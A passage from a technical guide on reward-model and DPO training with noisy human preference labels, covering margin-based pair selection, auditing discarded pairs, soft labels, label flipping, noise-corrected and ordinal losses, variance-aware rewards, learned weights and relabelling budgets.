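However, the absolute values don't show which scorer is wrong. The result would also have been 0.7 if the external model had been right and the policy had confidently preferred a fluent falsehood. In that case, the formula would skip a mistake that training should correct.

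The table applies the formula to that pair and to three invented ones.

| Pair | External signed margin | Implicit signed margin | Alignment potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and already learned | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Clear but not yet learned | 6.0 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Close call | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Huang and colleagues' mislabelled pair | 6.2 | −5.5 | 0.7 |

If all three methods used these margins, Deng and colleagues would pick the clear, learned pair first, Huang and colleagues the clear, unlearned one, and Qi and colleagues the mislabelled one.

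### Whose margin and whose labels

Much of the conflict comes from using "margin" for different measurements. A small margin from a strong outside judge suggests that two answers are about equally good, while a small margin from the policy before training may only mean that the policy has something to learn. A selection method can therefore favor large judge margins and small policy margins at the same time, as Huang and colleagues' formula does. Data selected with the formula beat a random 40% of the data by 2.5 and 6.2 points on length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rates for two models, and also beat data selected by either margin alone.

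The two kinds of margin measure different things. Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between external and implicit margins on UltraFeedback, but implicit margins from models with 1 and 3 billion parameters agreed closely. The quality of the scorer also matters. In experiments on HH-RLHF and WebGPT data, *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) found that selection by reward gap fell further behind the paper's own method when a weak, 1-billion-parameter reward model supplied the scores.

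The sign of the reward margin matters more than its size. Deng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO on 2,000 pairs from different parts of the margin ranking. Two of their datasets, TL;DR (comparisons of Reddit summaries) and HH-RLHF, have human labels. The table gives win rates judged by GPT-4.

| Training pairs | TL;DR | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
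| External margin, most positive | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| External margin, near zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| External margin, most negative | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
| Implicit margin, most positive | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Implicit margin, near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Implicit margin, most negative | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| Combined score, highest | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| All pairs | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

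Pairs with margins near zero did 3 to 10 points worse than random pairs, while those with the most negative margins did 14 to 57 points worse. On TL;DR, the pairs with the largest positive implicit margins also did much worse than random pairs.

In the training curves, loss fell as quickly on the most negative pairs as on the most positive ones, but it levelled off at a higher value on pairs near zero. Many of the most negative pairs are therefore easy to learn on their own, but they train the model toward the opposite preferences from the other pairs. This is evidence against treating every high-loss pair as beyond the model's capacity. It doesn't establish that the labels are wrong, because correct labels that contradict a common misconception would also be easy to learn.

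This makes the results of Qi and colleagues surprising. They rank pairs by signed margin, from lowest to highest, so the most negative pairs come first, even though their mathematical argument assumes that margins are zero or above. Yet on UltraFeedback, where the most negative pairs did so badly for Deng and colleagues, the 10% they selected slightly beat a random 10%, with a length-adjusted win rate of 18.4% against 17.5%.

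The scorers may account for the difference. Deng and colleagues' implicit scorer was trained on a sample of the same dataset, so a negative margin meant that a label went against the dataset's pattern. Qi and colleagues' scorer learned its preferences from other data, so its negative margins may partly reflect differences between the two sets of preferences. The selections also differ in size, and 2,000 pairs, only about 3% of UltraFeedback, would contain a larger share of extreme cases. Neither group ran both scorers under the same conditions, so these explanations are untested.

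Qi and colleagues also report beating Selective DPO, but they describe it as choosing pairs by policy margin and reward-model uncertainty. The published version of Selective DPO ranks pairs by held-out loss, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether hard or easy pairs are better.

The best training pairs may be those with intermediate margins. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, estimated how much each of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs would help on a validation set, then continued DPO on the lowest, middle or highest third. The lowest third made held-out loss worse. The highest third helped at first, then led to overfitting. Only the middle third steadily improved both the loss and the margin. The estimated benefit rose with the implicit margin (correlation up to 0.67), so this is some evidence against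 choosing pairs from either end of a margin ranking. They also found that a pair that helps one model can harm another, which is consistent with the effect of model size in Selective DPO.

### From DPO to reward models

Most of these experiments used DPO or a closely related method, and many used AI-generated labels. Gao and colleagues say they validated their principle only for DPO. A developer training a reward model on human choices can't simply adopt the thresholds from these experiments.

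One reason is that DPO trains a model to write answers, while a reward model only has to judge them. A small model may be unable to add two long numbers but still learn to recognise a careful calculation. A developer therefore can't use the 64% and 81% figures to decide how much reward-model data to keep.

DPO can also lower the probability of both answers, including the chosen one, as long as it lowers the rejected one more. Pang and colleagues link this effect, known as likelihood displacement, to pairs with similar answers and suggest it as a reason why close pairs harm DPO. A Bradley-Terry reward model doesn't have this problem because it scores answers instead of adjusting the probability of generating them.

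In Huang and colleagues' data, an external reward model chose the labels, so its signed margin was positive on every pair. Human labels can contradict the external model, which makes its margin negative. The alignment-potential formula doesn't detect these contradictions, because swapping the chosen and rejected answers leaves both absolute values unchanged. With human labels, a developer should at least check the sign of the external margin before using the formula, and treat a negative margin as a reason to inspect the pair.

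Of these four selection methods, only Qi and colleagues' was tested directly on reward models. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model on 10% of each dataset and measured its accuracy on RewardBench. SHP and the Anthropic data have human labels.

| Dataset | Smallest implicit margins, 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 |
| Anthropic helpful and harmless data | 70.5 | 68.0 | 71.1 |
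| Skywork | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 |
| RLHFlow | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 |

The selected pairs beat random pairs every time, which is good evidence that low-margin pairs can be useful for training a reward model. But training on all the pairs gave better results on four of the five datasets. On Skywork, accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 83.5% with all the pairs to 61.4% with the selected ones. The method mainly saves computing time, and a developer who has already paid for all the labels would gain little accuracy from it.

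Hard pairs are safer to use when someone has verified their labels. *RightDiff* (2026) trains a reward model that writes out its judgments. For reinforcement learning, it reserves 5,000 pairs that an earlier version of the model judged correctly in two to six of eight attempts. This leaves out pairs that the model already gets right and those it almost always gets wrong, which are the most likely to be mislabelled. Some of the data consists of programs with deliberately inserted bugs, so the correct choice is known even when the bug is hard to spot.

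A developer can adapt the finding about model size by training a larger reward model with cross-fitting and scoring the doubtful pairs again. If a margin goes from negative to clearly positive, the label was probably correct but hard for the smaller model. If it stays negative, the label may be wrong or both models may make the same error, and only people can determine which.

### Auditing the discard pile

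Before deleting pairs, a developer can check a sample by hand and count how many are wrong, hard or tied.

An AI judge is a poor substitute for human labelers here, because the pairs that filtering discards include the ones that are hardest for models. In a test for *VA-Judger* (2026), a reward model for video with sound, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on only 60% of 200 hard pairs. The researchers then had people label all 9,146 hard pairs.

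1. **Draw the sample.** Take 200 pairs at random from the discard pile, half with margins near zero and half with clearly negative ones, and report the two groups separately. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) similarly separates near-misses from clear pairs and has two annotators judge a stratified subset. If the filter removes only one of these groups, take all 200 from it.

2. **Hide the evidence.** Mix in 50 pairs that the filter kept, shuffle the order of the answers, and conceal the labels and margins. Otherwise the auditors will expect to find errors.

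3. **Provide time and tools.** Let auditors search for facts, run code and use a calculator, with perhaps ten minutes per pair. The original annotators may have had far less, and a second hurried judgment would repeat their mistakes. Send specialist questions to specialists.

4. **Get two independent judgments.** Ask each auditor to choose an answer and name the detail that decided it. For the Versailles pair, that would be the date.

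5. **Count the results.** If both auditors reject the recorded label, count it as wrong. If both support it, count the pair as hard. If they split, count it as a tie.

These counts need a correction, because two people judging a toss-up will agree by chance half the time. Suppose the auditors reject 90 of the 200 labels, support 60 and split on 50. If all the splits come from toss-ups, the sample contains about 100 toss-ups, of which 25 look wrong and 25 look hard. The corrected counts are

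$$\text{wrong} = 90 - 25 = 65, \qquad \text{hard} = 60 - 25 = 35, \qquad \text{tied} = 100.$$

The share of wrong labels is then about 33%, give or take nine percentage points. The correction assumes that auditors always agree on pairs that aren't toss-ups. Collecting more votes on the pairs where they disagree would test this assumption.

If the filter discarded 20,000 pairs like these, it would remove about 6,500 wrong labels and 3,500 correct ones that the model hasn't learned to predict.

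The auditors' reasons are as useful as the counts. If most of the hard pairs depend on dates, sums or code, the developer can exempt those prompts from the filter and delete the other pairs it flags. If hard pairs outnumber wrong ones and don't fall into any clear group, the filter is removing more good labels than bad ones, and the developer shouldn't use it.

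## Keeping doubtful pairs and changing the loss

Deleting a pair is the same as multiplying its loss by zero. If a developer finds that many of the pairs a filter would remove are labeled correctly, they can keep those pairs and change the loss so that doubtful labels have less effect or a different one. Each change assumes something about why the label is doubtful, and a loss that suits pairs on which annotators disagreed can do harm when the label is plainly wrong.

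### Soft labels and smoothing

A soft label is a training target between 0 and 1 in place of a definite choice. If the target for the chosen answer is $1-\alpha$ and $d$ is the signed margin, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\alpha)\ln\sigma(d) - \alpha\ln\sigma(-d).$$

The gradient is still the prediction minus the target, $\sigma(d) - (1-\alpha)$. It reaches zero, and the loss is lowest, at

$$d = \ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

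This best margin is 2.20 for $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1.39 for $\alpha = 0.2$. With a definite label, $\alpha$ is zero and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the loss falls to 0.33 at a margin of 2.20 and then rises to 0.51 at a margin of 5, so a single label can't push two scores arbitrarily far apart.

Label smoothing uses the same $\alpha$ for every pair. It shrinks the margins that minimise the loss by exactly as much as randomly swapping a share $\alpha$ of the labels would. Unlike swapping, it adds no randomness, but it doesn't help separate right labels from wrong ones. At the start of training, it multiplies both the mean and the standard deviation of the gradient by $1-2\alpha$, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same. Any benefit comes later, when the cap on margins slows memorisation.

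Soft labels are more useful when they differ between pairs. If five people split 4–1, the target is 0.8, and training on it gives the same average gradient as training on all five votes separately. A 3–0 vote gives a target of 1, so again no finite margin minimizes the loss, even though three votes are weak evidence that everyone would agree. Adding one imaginary vote to each side lowers the target to 0.8.

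A developer with only one label per pair can set the target from the annotator's stated strength of preference. *Beyond Binary Preferences* gives 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example targets for four grades of strength, which correspond to best margins of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. These targets are guesses, but the developer can replace them with agreement rates from the double-labelled sample. If a second annotator agrees with 62% of the "slightly better" labels, the target for that grade should be about 0.62.

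Soft labels fail when the votes are misleading. In the dead-links example, 60% of annotators chose the worse answer, so a target of 0.6 for that answer trains the reward model to repeat their mistake.

### Flipping labels

Flipping a label sets $\alpha$ to 1. This recovers all the correct labels when a known fault reversed them, such as an import script that swapped two columns. It is much riskier when the only evidence of an error is that a reward model scores the rejected response higher.

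If a share $c$ of the suspect labels is correct, keeping them moves training in the right direction by a net $2c-1$ per label, deleting them contributes nothing, and flipping them contributes $1-2c$, so flipping helps only if more of the labels are wrong than right. For example, flipping the 100 HH-RLHF labels that influence functions marked as most suspect would correct 47 labels and make 38 correct ones wrong.

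In *Secrets of RLHF*, Wang and colleagues flipped the labels in the two lowest tenths of HH-RLHF and retrained a reward model on each. These models did much better than the ones trained on the original labels, which had done worse than chance. The improvement is almost guaranteed, because flipping every label in a training set only reverses the sign of $d$ in the loss, so a model that would have learned the scores $r$ learns $-r$ instead. Apart from random differences between runs, 40% accuracy becomes 60%. The researchers take the improvement as confirmation that their scores identify incorrect preferences, but it only shows again that these labels contradict the rest of the data. It adds no evidence that people would support the flipped versions.

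Flipping also adds the scoring model's biases to the data. In the rice example, a signed filter would delete the label from the annotator who noticed the unsafe two-week limit, but flipping would turn it into a second label favoring the unsafe answer.

Even with a perfect scorer, flipping makes the leaning pairs look unanimous, as a signed filter does, and the new model becomes overconfident. Wang and colleagues observed something like this when they flipped the labels of the tenth of pairs with the lowest reward margins within the full dataset. The model's predicted probabilities gathered near 0 and 1 after about 5,000 training steps, compared with 10,000 in ordinary training. They interpret the faster convergence as better learning of what people intended, but removing the opposing labels would speed up convergence whether or not those labels were wrong.

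### Correcting for a known flip rate

Suppose a fault swaps a known share $\epsilon$ of the labels at random, and nobody knows which ones. Write $\ell(d) = -\ln\sigma(d)$ for the ordinary loss. The corrected loss is

$$\tilde\ell(d) = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(d) - \epsilon\,\ell(-d)}{1-2\epsilon}.$$

Averaged over the random swaps, it equals the loss on the original labels, because the terms in $\ell(-d)$ cancel. Its gradient is

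$$\sigma(d) - \frac{1-\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}.$$

The target is now above 1. Unlike smoothing, which moves targets towards one half, this correction moves them away from it to undo the shrinkage that the swaps caused.

The two possible gradients on a pair are $1/(1-2\epsilon)$ apart, so if a share $p'$ of the noisy labels favours one answer, the variance is

$$\frac{p'(1-p')}{(1-2\epsilon)^2}.$$

The table gives the result for a clear pair, on which 95% of people choose the same answer.

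| Flip rate | Targets in place of 1 and 0 | Gradient variance | Relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 and 0 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.13 and −0.13 | 0.19 | 4 |
| 20% | 1.33 and −0.33 | 0.49 | 10 |
| 30% | 1.75 and −0.75 | 1.36 | 29 |
| 40% | 3.00 and −2.00 | 6.05 | 127 |
| 45% | 5.50 and −4.50 | 24.80 | 522 |

The formula divides by zero at a flip rate of 50%, because the labels then carry no information. At lower rates, the correction fixes the margins but can't recover the lost information, because it divides the signal and the noise by the same number. The developer therefore still needs ten times as many labels at a flip rate of 20%.

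A target above 1 has another drawback. On a pair with one label, the corrected loss keeps falling without limit as the margin grows, so memorisation pays even more than under the ordinary loss. A safer version puts the swaps into the prediction instead:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln\bigl[\epsilon + (1-2\epsilon)\,\sigma(d)\bigr].$$

This loss can't fall below $-\ln(1-\epsilon)$, and with enough labels it leads to the same margins. It also reduces the effect of labels that the model strongly contradicts. If the model gives the recorded choice a 5% chance and $\epsilon$ is 0.2, the gradient's size is 0.12, compared with 0.95 under the ordinary loss. The loss therefore acts as a gentle signed filter, with the same risk of discounting a correct label that the model hasn't learned to predict.

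Both versions assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong. Wang and colleagues report that they tried traditional methods for noisy labels and found them poorly suited to preferences for this reason, but they give no results. In the running example, about 10% of labels count as wrong, but they are honest minority votes, which the Bradley-Terry model already allows for. Setting $\epsilon$ to 0.1 corrects for them twice, which raises the best margin on leaning pairs from 1.10 to 1.47. On clear pairs, only 5% of labels oppose the majority, fewer than the assumed 10%, so no finite margin is best and the scores keep moving apart.

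The correction is better suited to faults and careless annotators. In Cai and Li's model, a user with an attentiveness of 0.25 behaves like an attentive user whose choices are flipped 37.5% of the time. A developer could set a separate $\epsilon$ for that user's labels.

### Margins inside the loss

For Llama 2, Meta used stated strength to demand a wider gap between the scores when the preference was stronger:

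$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln\sigma\bigl(d - m\bigr).$$

*Beyond Binary Preferences* lists one set of margins that Meta tried: 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". It also gives the scaled loss from HelpSteer2, which multiplies the ordinary loss by 3, 2 or 1.

The two losses treat disagreement differently. In the rice example, one annotator marks the safe answer "much better" and the other marks the unsafe answer "slightly better". The table shows how strongly each label pushes the score difference under each loss.

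| Loss | Push towards the safe answer | Push towards the unsafe answer | Net push towards the safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| With margins of 3 and 1 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Scaled by 3 and 1 | 2.07 | 0.31 | 1.76 |

The margins barely change the balance here, while scaling makes the strong preference dominate. This helps when the confident annotator has checked the facts, but scaling also triples the effect of a confident mistake.

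With margins, the developer can no longer read the model's predictions as vote shares. If everyone who judges a clear pair marks their choice "significantly better", the score difference that minimizes the loss rises from 2.94 to 5.89. On a leaning pair that everyone marks "slightly better", it rises from 1.10 to 1.78, which the logistic function converts to 86% although only 75% of people agree. Margins also widen the spread of rewards the policy receives, so the penalty for drifting from the reference model is weaker relative to those rewards. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3.

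*Secrets of RLHF* replaces the fixed margins with the mean signed margin $\hat\mu$ from its ten-model vote. The loss should be

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln\sigma(d - \hat\mu),$$

but the paper prints $-[\ln\sigma(d) - \hat\mu]$, with the margin outside the logistic function. In that position $\hat\mu$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the new model's weights, so it has no effect on the gradient. Anyone who copies the printed formula will train an ordinary reward model. The team's results with the margin differ from those of ordinary training, so its code probably had the margin in the right place.

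With the correct formula, a negative $\hat\mu$ weakens a suspect label. For the mislabelled HH-RLHF pair about studying for a test, $\hat\mu$ is −5.86, and when the new model scores both answers equally, the gradient is only −0.003 instead of −0.5. But the gradient never reaches zero, and it is −0.5 if the new model's margin reaches −5.86, in agreement with the ten models. With a soft label of $\sigma(\hat\mu)$, the gradient at that point is zero.

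### What happened on HH-RLHF in 2024

In *Secrets of RLHF*, Wang and colleagues compared ordinary training with four alternatives: flipping suspect labels, adding the adaptive margin, doing both, and combining soft labels with the margin. They tracked accuracy on three versions of the validation set, one with the original human labels, one with GPT-4's labels, and one with only the pairs on which the two agreed.

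On the original labels, accuracy with ordinary training and with the margin alone peaked around 4,500 steps and then declined. Accuracy with the three methods that flipped or softened labels stayed steady on all three sets, but peaked lower on the original labels. The difference between gradients that stop and gradients that keep updating the model would explain this pattern.

Stopping earlier might have achieved much of the same benefit. Each step used 32 pairs and the training set had about 153,000, so 4,500 steps is slightly less than one pass through the data. The decline began at about the point where the model started to see the same labels again. The researchers also found that the methods differed mainly on validation pairs that were ambiguous or possibly mislabelled, where the choice between human and GPT-4 labels matters most.

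They then trained policies with each reward model and removed the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model. With ordinary training or the margin alone, the policy's drift accelerated late in the run and its perplexity, a measure of how unlikely its text is under a language model, fluctuated. With the other three reward models, the drift grew steadily. Removing the penalty makes a reward model's flaws easier to see, but developers normally keep it, and the runs don't show how much stability the changes would add with the penalty in place.

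The team reported fuller results in a later paper, *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). They set the soft label for every pair to $\sigma(\hat\mu)$. GPT-4 Turbo compared the resulting policies with one trained on an ordinary reward model, using 100 prompts for each test. The table gives wins and losses, and the rest were ties.

| Reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Reddit summaries | News summaries |
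|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive margin | 22–6 | 21–21 | 65–25 | 49–36 |
| Flipped labels | 66–10 | 20–20 | 53–42 | 53–35 |
| Flipped labels and margin | 59–6 | 28–16 | 67–25 | 52–34 |
| Soft labels from the ten-model mean | 69–7 | 24–16 | 64–28 | 61–34 |

The harmlessness gains from flipping and softening are too large to be due to chance. *Secrets of RLHF* gives an example that suggests where they came from. A homeless user writes that they want to live in a Walmart. The ordinary policy's response is only that it can't provide any information, while the response from the policy trained with soft labels and a margin explains the risk and suggests local organisations that could help. On helpfulness, even the best result, 28–16, could be due to chance. On Reddit summaries, the margin helped more than flipping, which Wang and colleagues attribute to cleaner labels. About 15% of the summary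 pairs had a negative mean margin, compared with 25% in HH-RLHF.

On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended prompts, the soft-label policy scored 55.3 against 50 for the ordinary one. Its answers were 14% longer, and AI judges tend to favour longer answers.

The paper's formula defines $\alpha$ as the smoothing weight on the rejected answer, but the paper reports using 0.8 for the strongest tenth of the data, which would nearly reverse the best labels. The values make sense only if $\alpha$ is the weight on the chosen answer. In that case, the values of 0.05 and 0.2 that the researchers used on the weakest tenth amount to softened label flips, and the loss is lowest at reward margins of −2.94 and −1.39, respectively.

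The soft-label method also makes no further use of the human labels once the ten models have scored the pairs. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers reverses the signs of both $\hat\mu$ and $d$, which leaves the loss unchanged. The new model learns to copy the ten-model average, including any mistake that all ten share. Neither paper's main comparison includes a reward model trained without the suspect pairs, so neither shows that keeping them is better than filtering.

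### Grades as ordered categories

Fixed margins and soft labels both need someone to pick the numbers. In March 2026, *Beyond Binary Preferences* proposed learning them. It treats each grade as a range of score differences, separated by thresholds that the training adjusts along with the reward model. With three grades and thresholds $0 < \zeta_1 < \zeta_2 < \zeta_3$, the probabilities are

$$P(\text{A much better}) = \sigma(d-\zeta_3),$$
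$$P(\text{A better}) = \sigma(d-\zeta_2) - \sigma(d-\zeta_3),$$
$$P(\text{A slightly better}) = \sigma(d-\zeta_1) - \sigma(d-\zeta_2),$$

where $d$ is now A's score minus B's. The formulas for B mirror these, and a tie takes up the rest. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the grade that the annotator gave.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and A scores 1 point higher than B ($d = 1$). The model then gives a 12% chance to "A much better", 26% to "A better", 24% to "A slightly better", 20% to a tie and 18% to any preference for B. The loss for a "slightly better" label is lowest at $d = 1$, midway between its thresholds, so training on that label doesn't widen the gap beyond 1 point. The loss for a tie is lowest at $d = 0$. Only a "much better" label has a loss that keeps falling as the gap widens. Training can therefore use close pairs as evidence that their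 scores should be close, whereas deleting the pairs or giving them ordinary labels loses that information.

The thresholds need a penalty on their size. If the model fits every grade in the training data, multiplying all the scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 lowers the loss further, so without a penalty they can keep growing.

The researchers trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters separately on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The table averages the six results for each loss. The ordinal loss shown is the version with the same thresholds for preferences in either direction.

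| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Learned thresholds | 78.5 | 63.8 |
| Scaled by stated strength | 76.8 | 62.0 |
| Fixed margins | 75.4 | 62.8 |
| Soft labels by stated strength | 73.8 | 59.9 |

The ordinal loss has the highest averages, but it isn't best in every setting. On RewardBench it was best in three of the six settings, scaling was best in two, and soft labels were best in the other, four points ahead of the ordinal loss. On RM-Bench, fixed margins beat the ordinal loss in two settings. None of these losses is a safe choice for a new model without testing.

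These comparisons leave out plain Bradley-Terry training, which appears only in a separate test with the Llama model trained on HelpSteer2. In that test, the ordinal loss cut RewardBench errors from 433 to 282. That is a large improvement, but every model trained for eight passes. The Bradley-Terry loss keeps rewarding wider margins, so repetition harms it more, and it might have done better with one or two passes. The paper also reports that the average margin on wrong answers fell by 87%, from 3.83 to 0.50. Part of that fall may come from the penalty on the thresholds, which holds all the scores to a smaller scale. Dividing every score by five would also shrink the margins without correcting any errors.

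The model did learn something about strength. On 448 test pairs, it predicted the grade to within one level 72.5% of the time. The best model trained with one of the other losses reached 48.7%, using thresholds that the researchers fitted after training.

### Divided votes and reward variance

A soft label of 0.5 gives the same target whether people find two answers equally good or have strong, opposite preferences. The Bradley-Terry model can express both cases only by narrowing the score difference. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, from May 2026, gives each answer a mean reward $r$ and a standard deviation $s$ instead. The chance of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is

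$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 55% preference can now mean that the means are 0.13 apart with a combined standard deviation of 1, or that they are 1 apart with a combined standard deviation of 8.

Votes alone can't settle which of these is true, because multiplying every $r$ and $s$ by the same number leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The method adds two "anchor" labels per answer, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. If the chances of exceeding them are $q_1$ and $q_2$, and $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, then

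$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1.$$

With thresholds of −1 and 1, an answer that passes the lower one 84% of the time and the higher one 50% of the time has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2.

The researchers tested a 3-billion-parameter model on datasets with several votes per pair. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench and on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences. For the last row, the AI judge DeepSeek-V4-Flash supplied the anchor labels.

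| Training | MultiPref, RewardBench | MultiPref, PPE-P | HelpSteer3, RewardBench | HelpSteer3, PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels from votes | 71.7% | 59.3% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Majority labels | 75.9% | 57.1% | 77.7% | 60.3% |
| Mean and variance, no anchors | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| Mean and variance, with anchors | 80.4% | 58.2% | 83.8% | 61.4% |

Predicting a variance did little by itself. Adding anchors raised RewardBench accuracy by four to nine points over soft labels, but accuracy on human preferences rose by only half a point for HelpSteer3 and fell by about a point for MultiPref. Anchors add an outside judge's quality label for every answer, so the RewardBench gain may come from that extra supervision rather than from a better model of disagreement. Training an ordinary reward model with the same quality labels would distinguish between the two explanations.

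Soft labels improved the predicted probabilities on PPE-P more than they improved accuracy. After training on MultiPref, the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, was 0.236 with soft labels and 0.295 with majority labels. Reward models trained on either kind of label picked the best of several answers about equally well. But when the researchers used the reward models to train policies by reinforcement learning, the quality of policies trained with the majority-label model soon fell, as measured by a larger reward model.

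The variance estimates can also be used during selection to penalise answers whose quality is uncertain, by scoring each answer at a low quantile of its reward distribution, such as $r - 1.28s$ for the 10% quantile. Lower quantiles led to better selections in the anchored model.

### Learning how much each label should count

Weighting votes is a compromise between keeping a doubtful pair and deleting it. If every vote on a pair has the same weight, that weight affects the pair's influence on the rest of the model but not the pair's own best margin. If the weights depend on whether the model agrees with the label, the best margin changes too. On a leaning pair, where the votes split 75/25, giving the minority votes a third of the normal weight makes the effective split 90/10 and doubles the best margin from 1.10 to 2.20.

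Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DORM*, set the weights in two stages. The starting weight is

$$w_0 = e^{\,u-\gamma q},$$

where $u$ is the variance of the model's predictions when random parts of the network are switched off, $q$ measures how far the average prediction is from the label, and $\gamma$ sets the penalty for disagreement. This favours examples on which the model is unsure and marks down those on which it confidently contradicts the label. On HelpSteer2, examples with close human scores had average values of 0.23 for $u$ and 0.34 for $q$. Examples with artificial noise had 0.14 and 0.62. If $\gamma$ is 1, the close examples get about 1.4 times the weight of the noisy ones.

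The second stage trains the reward model on the weighted data and keeps adjusting the weights to lower the loss on a trusted validation set, with a penalty for moving far from the starting values. In an experiment with a 12-billion-parameter model and 50,000 training examples, RewardBench accuracy was 85.3% with ordinary training, 86.4% with the starting weights alone, 89.1% with validation-guided weights alone and 90.2% with both. The runs without validation-guided weights also trained on the 3,500 validation examples, so extra data doesn't explain the gain. Each pass took 3.5 hours instead of 2.4 in a similar comparison.

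These results provide less evidence about individual labels than the formula suggests, because Zhang and colleagues assigned the weights to whole datasets to save computation. The method therefore learned how to mix five sources. HelpSteer2's weight rose from 0.26 to 0.32, while that of OffsetBias, a set designed to reduce judges' biases, fell from 0.16 to 0.06. A falling weight doesn't prove that a source has bad labels, since the model may have little left to learn from it.

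The test with flipped labels fits this reading. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 69.5% with DORM and 66.8% with ordinary training when no labels were flipped. With 10,000 of the 50,000 training labels flipped, the scores were 65.6% and 62.0%. DORM's advantage grew from 2.7 points to 3.6, so most of it was present without the added noise. DORM also trains on ratings with a squared-error loss, and nobody has shown that the same gains carry over to a Bradley-Terry model with one label per pair.

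### Better losses or better data

*Skywork-Reward-V2* gives a reason to expect little from a new loss alone. Its developers compared a 27-billion-parameter reward model, trained with the ordinary loss on their earlier data, with other models built from the same Gemma base. Every model with a modified loss averaged lower across seven benchmarks. The closest in their main results, LDL-Reward, averaged 71.0, against 71.2 for the model with the ordinary loss. LDL-Reward scored higher on the original RewardBench, 95.0 to 94.3, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have picked it.

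Skywork's developers caution that the finding covers one series of models. The original model's data was already carefully selected, so a noise-tolerant loss would have had less noise to correct. Still, when they improved the data and kept the ordinary loss, a model with only 1.7 billion parameters averaged 75.2. A different loss is worth trying for the developer with a stalled reward model if there is specific evidence about the noise, such as repeated votes, grades or a known fault, and that evidence should determine how the noise is treated.

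| Reason for doubt | Treatment | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Several people voted and split | Soft label equal to the vote share | Copies mistakes that most voters share |
| One annotator chose "slightly better" | Ordinal loss, or a soft label based on measured agreement | Annotators may use the grades differently |
| People have strong, opposite preferences | Soft label, or a variance-aware model if the division itself matters | The variance needs outside quality labels |
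| A fault or careless annotator flipped labels at a known rate | Corrected loss with the flip rate inside the prediction | Counts honest minority votes as errors |
| A fact-check or code test contradicts the label | Flip the label | Few, if the check is sound |
| Only the reward model contradicts the label | Lower its weight and have people check a sample | Discounts correct labels that are hard to learn |
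| One source of data seems worse than the others | Learned weights for each source | Depends on a clean, representative validation set |
| Margins keep growing on repeated passes | Train for one pass, or smooth labels lightly | Smoothed predictions understate clear preferences |
| Most annotators share a mistake | New labels from people with time and tools | None of these losses can detect the error |

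## Collecting more labels in rounds

Filters and modified losses only make better use of existing labels. A developer with money for more labels can either have more people label the old pairs or collect labels for new ones.

### Old pairs or new ones

If a share $p$ of people prefer one answer, the majority of three votes matches the popular choice with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p).$$

| Share choosing the more popular answer | One vote | Majority of three | Majority of five |
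|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 57% | 59% |
| 75% | 75% | 84% | 90% |
| 95% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

Extra votes do the most good on leaning pairs. They do little on near toss-ups, and clear pairs hardly need them.

The third vote can't change the majority if the first two agree, so it is often unnecessary. In the running example, the first two agree 74% of the time, so a majority of three takes 1.26 extra labels per pair on average. Relabelling all 100,000 pairs this way would take 126,000 labels and cut the number of mislabelled pairs from about 10,000 to 5,000, or one error removed for every 25 labels. Labelling new pairs instead could more than double the number of pairs, which added one or two points of accuracy in the early scaling experiments.

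For training, a vote on a new pair is usually more useful than another vote on an old one. Both votes give the same evidence about a cue that many pairs share, such as politeness, but the new pair also adds a prompt the reward model hasn't seen.

Relabelling takes fewer judgments per corrected error if it targets suspect pairs. Suppose a filter flags 20,000 pairs, and an audit like the one described earlier suggests that 6,500 have wrong labels, 3,500 are correct but hard, and the rest are ties. Two careful judgments on each flagged pair, 40,000 in total, would correct the errors at about six judgments per error. But deleting the flagged pairs would remove the same errors without any new judgments, so relabelling gains only 10,000 usable labels over deletion. Collecting 40,000 ordinary labels on new pairs would yield about 28,000 that match the majority, and ordinary labels are cheaper than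 careful ones.

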